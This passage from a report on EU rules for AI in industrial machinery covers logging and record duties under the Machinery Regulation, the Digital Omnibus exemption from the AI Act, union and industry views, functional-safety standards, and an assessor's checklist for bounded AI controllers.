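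The one-year duty concerns only software that performs a safety function. It probably covers the enforcer's records if the manufacturer relies on the enforcer to keep people safe, but probably not if independent, certified functions protect people and the enforcer only prevents scrap and wasted energy. The duty serves only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and it gives an injured worker no right to see the data.

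Two other rules in the section apply to all control systems. For five years after each upload of safety software, a log must show the version and any data about interventions. The manufacturer must set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An adaptive monitor can probably comply if it stays below a fixed maximum and the risk assessment covers the whole range up to that maximum.

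The five-year retention period for a version of the bounding model starts at upload and can end before the retention period for records that refer to that version. Suppose the manufacturer uploads version 12 in March 2027 and the plant still uses it in 2033. The five years end in March 2032, but nobody can replay the records from 2033 without version 12. The plant should keep each version for as long as it keeps any record that refers to it.

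Other parts of Annex III support the same records. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to that software. Where relevant, self-evolving machinery must also communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why". The text doesn't specify whether "why" means the AI's own reason. A message such as "inflow limited to 8 because the valve closes slowly" would at least show the operator what to expect.

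It is also unclear which machines are self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition and warns that the term may cover more machines than many technologists assume. It may therefore include a network that learned in a simulator and no longer changes. The cautious course is to meet the rules anyway, since a bounded system already has most of what they require.

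The Machinery Regulation applies its strictest conformity procedures, which always involve an outside assessment body, to self-evolving safety components that use machine learning to perform the safety function itself. A manufacturer who uses a learned policy only to propose actions, and conventional software for protection, has a good argument that these procedures do not apply.

Anyone who adds an AI to an existing line takes on the duties of a manufacturer if the change is a "substantial modification". The change must be one that the original manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk so much that the machine needs certain additional protection. If the AI can only choose among commands that the existing safeguards cover, the change may not qualify, but the plant needs a risk assessment to support that conclusion.

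Official guidance is late. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the first chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. These chapters cover protection against corruption of software and data, and parts of section 1.2.1, including the five-year log. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, and many manufacturers will have to prepare for January without it.

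### What changed under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 would have added a second set of rules for AI that protects people from machinery. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from the direct application of most of these rules, leaving only a few provisions of the Act in force for machinery, including the definition of high-risk AI.

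The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by law. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have two months to object and can extend this to four, so the Commission has to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

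The Digital Omnibus also clarified that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its purpose. Other AI is not a safety component if it solely serves non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or automation. For a bounded AI, the classification may depend on whether an assessor considers its failure with or without the enforcer, and the text does not specify which. A manufacturer who argues that the AI's failure would endanger nobody is relying on the enforcer and the safety functions, and has to show that they work.

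Industry associations had campaigned for the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that it spares manufacturers a double conformity assessment and saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), by the German electrical industry association ZVEI, quotes a much lower Commission estimate of the additional costs, €23,850 to €40,400 where a company can use existing systems, and considers it too low. The two figures may not cover the same work, so the real saving is uncertain. During the negotiations, the German machine builders' association VDMA even recommended keeping the original provisions if lawmakers could agree only on a halfway solution, which might cause more confusion.

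The unions consider the change a risk to workers. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They object that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that safeguards are now unsettled for two years, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them.

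The "limbo" results partly from the general delay. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products to August 2028, so until then machinery loses no protection it would have had under the amended timetable. Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. This is fair for data quality and bias, but they overlook the rules in section 1.2.1 on the task, decision data and correction. Their forklift would probably have to record decision data from January 2027 if it is a new model with self-evolving AI, although neither the driver nor the safety representative would have a right to see the data.

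Their concern about the content of the new rules is harder to answer. If the Commission misses the deadline or weakens a requirement, machinery will have less protection than other regulated products. Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't fill that gap, because standards explain how to meet a legal requirement but don't create one. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the standards for the AI Act. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the AI Act standards had appeared, on quality management.

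A manufacturer designing a machine now can still prepare, because the law already lists the AI Act requirements that the Commission has to reflect.

### Standards for functional safety and AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. A learned proposer behind conventional safeguards is an example of the second use. Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that, as a technical report, TR 5469 gives information and good practice, not mandatory requirements. A supplier can follow its advice but can't use it as proof of conformity.

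Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance again includes conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI in its scope. The requirements project began in May 2024, and voting on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. That draft can still change considerably. For now, an assessor can judge a conventional enforcer that performs a safety function by IEC 61508, which does not depend on how the AI works.

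### An assessor's checklist

Much of the evidence about the AI itself should come from how the company manages it. *AI Asset Management for Manufacturing (AIM4M)* (Rauh, Süner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process that follows an AI in a factory from the first idea to its retirement. People have to approve the AI before full development and again before release, and "AI cards" document its purpose, data, model and deployment. The researchers have not yet tested the process in a case study. The process does not cover bounding models, but a company could require the same approvals for each new version of one.

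For the bound, documents alone are weak evidence, so the checklist pairs each one with a check that the assessor can make on site.

| Subject | Evidence to request | Check on site |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The list of typed commands and their limits | Send an unlisted command from the AI's computer |
| Hazards | A table that links each hazard to a rule, a sensor and the assumptions behind the rule | Pick one assumption, such as the drying time, and ask who would notice if it changed |
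| Permitted actions | The synthesis result or proof, with the version of the tool | Calculate one case near a limit by hand |
| Forbidden proposals | The chosen response and the design of the fallback | Disconnect the AI and watch the fallback take over |
| Timing | Results of the pause experiment | Repeat it with the drive disconnected |
| Fit with the plant | Recorded runs, fitted bounds and the date of the last revalidation | Compare that date with the maintenance log |
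| Protection | Signatures, access rights and the list of routes to each controller | Try to load an old version of the model |
| Decision records | A complete record for every command | Pick ten movements from the valve's own history and ask for their records |
| Replay and event log | The latest results, with an explanation for every deviation | Insert a false record into a copy and see whether the replay finds it |
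| Operation | Indicators broken down by operating state | Ask for the worst hour, not the monthly average |
| Law | The risk assessment, the reasons for the machine's classification and the retention periods | Ask for the oldest record that the plant still has to keep, and replay it |
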